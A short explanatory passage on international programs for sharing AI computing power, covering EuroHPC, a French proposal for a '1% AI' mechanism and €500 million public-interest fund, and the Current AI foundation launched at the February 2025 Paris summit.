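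Funded programs for sharing computing exist mainly among countries that can already afford some of their own. EuroHPC, a joint European body, buys supercomputers and gives researchers and companies in participating countries time on them. For poorer countries, a French commission proposed a "1% AI" mechanism to pay for computing, along with a €500 million fund for AI in the public interest. The Paris AI summit of February 2025 launched Current AI, a foundation with an initial $400 million, mainly to support open data and tools rather than to buy chips for countries that have none.
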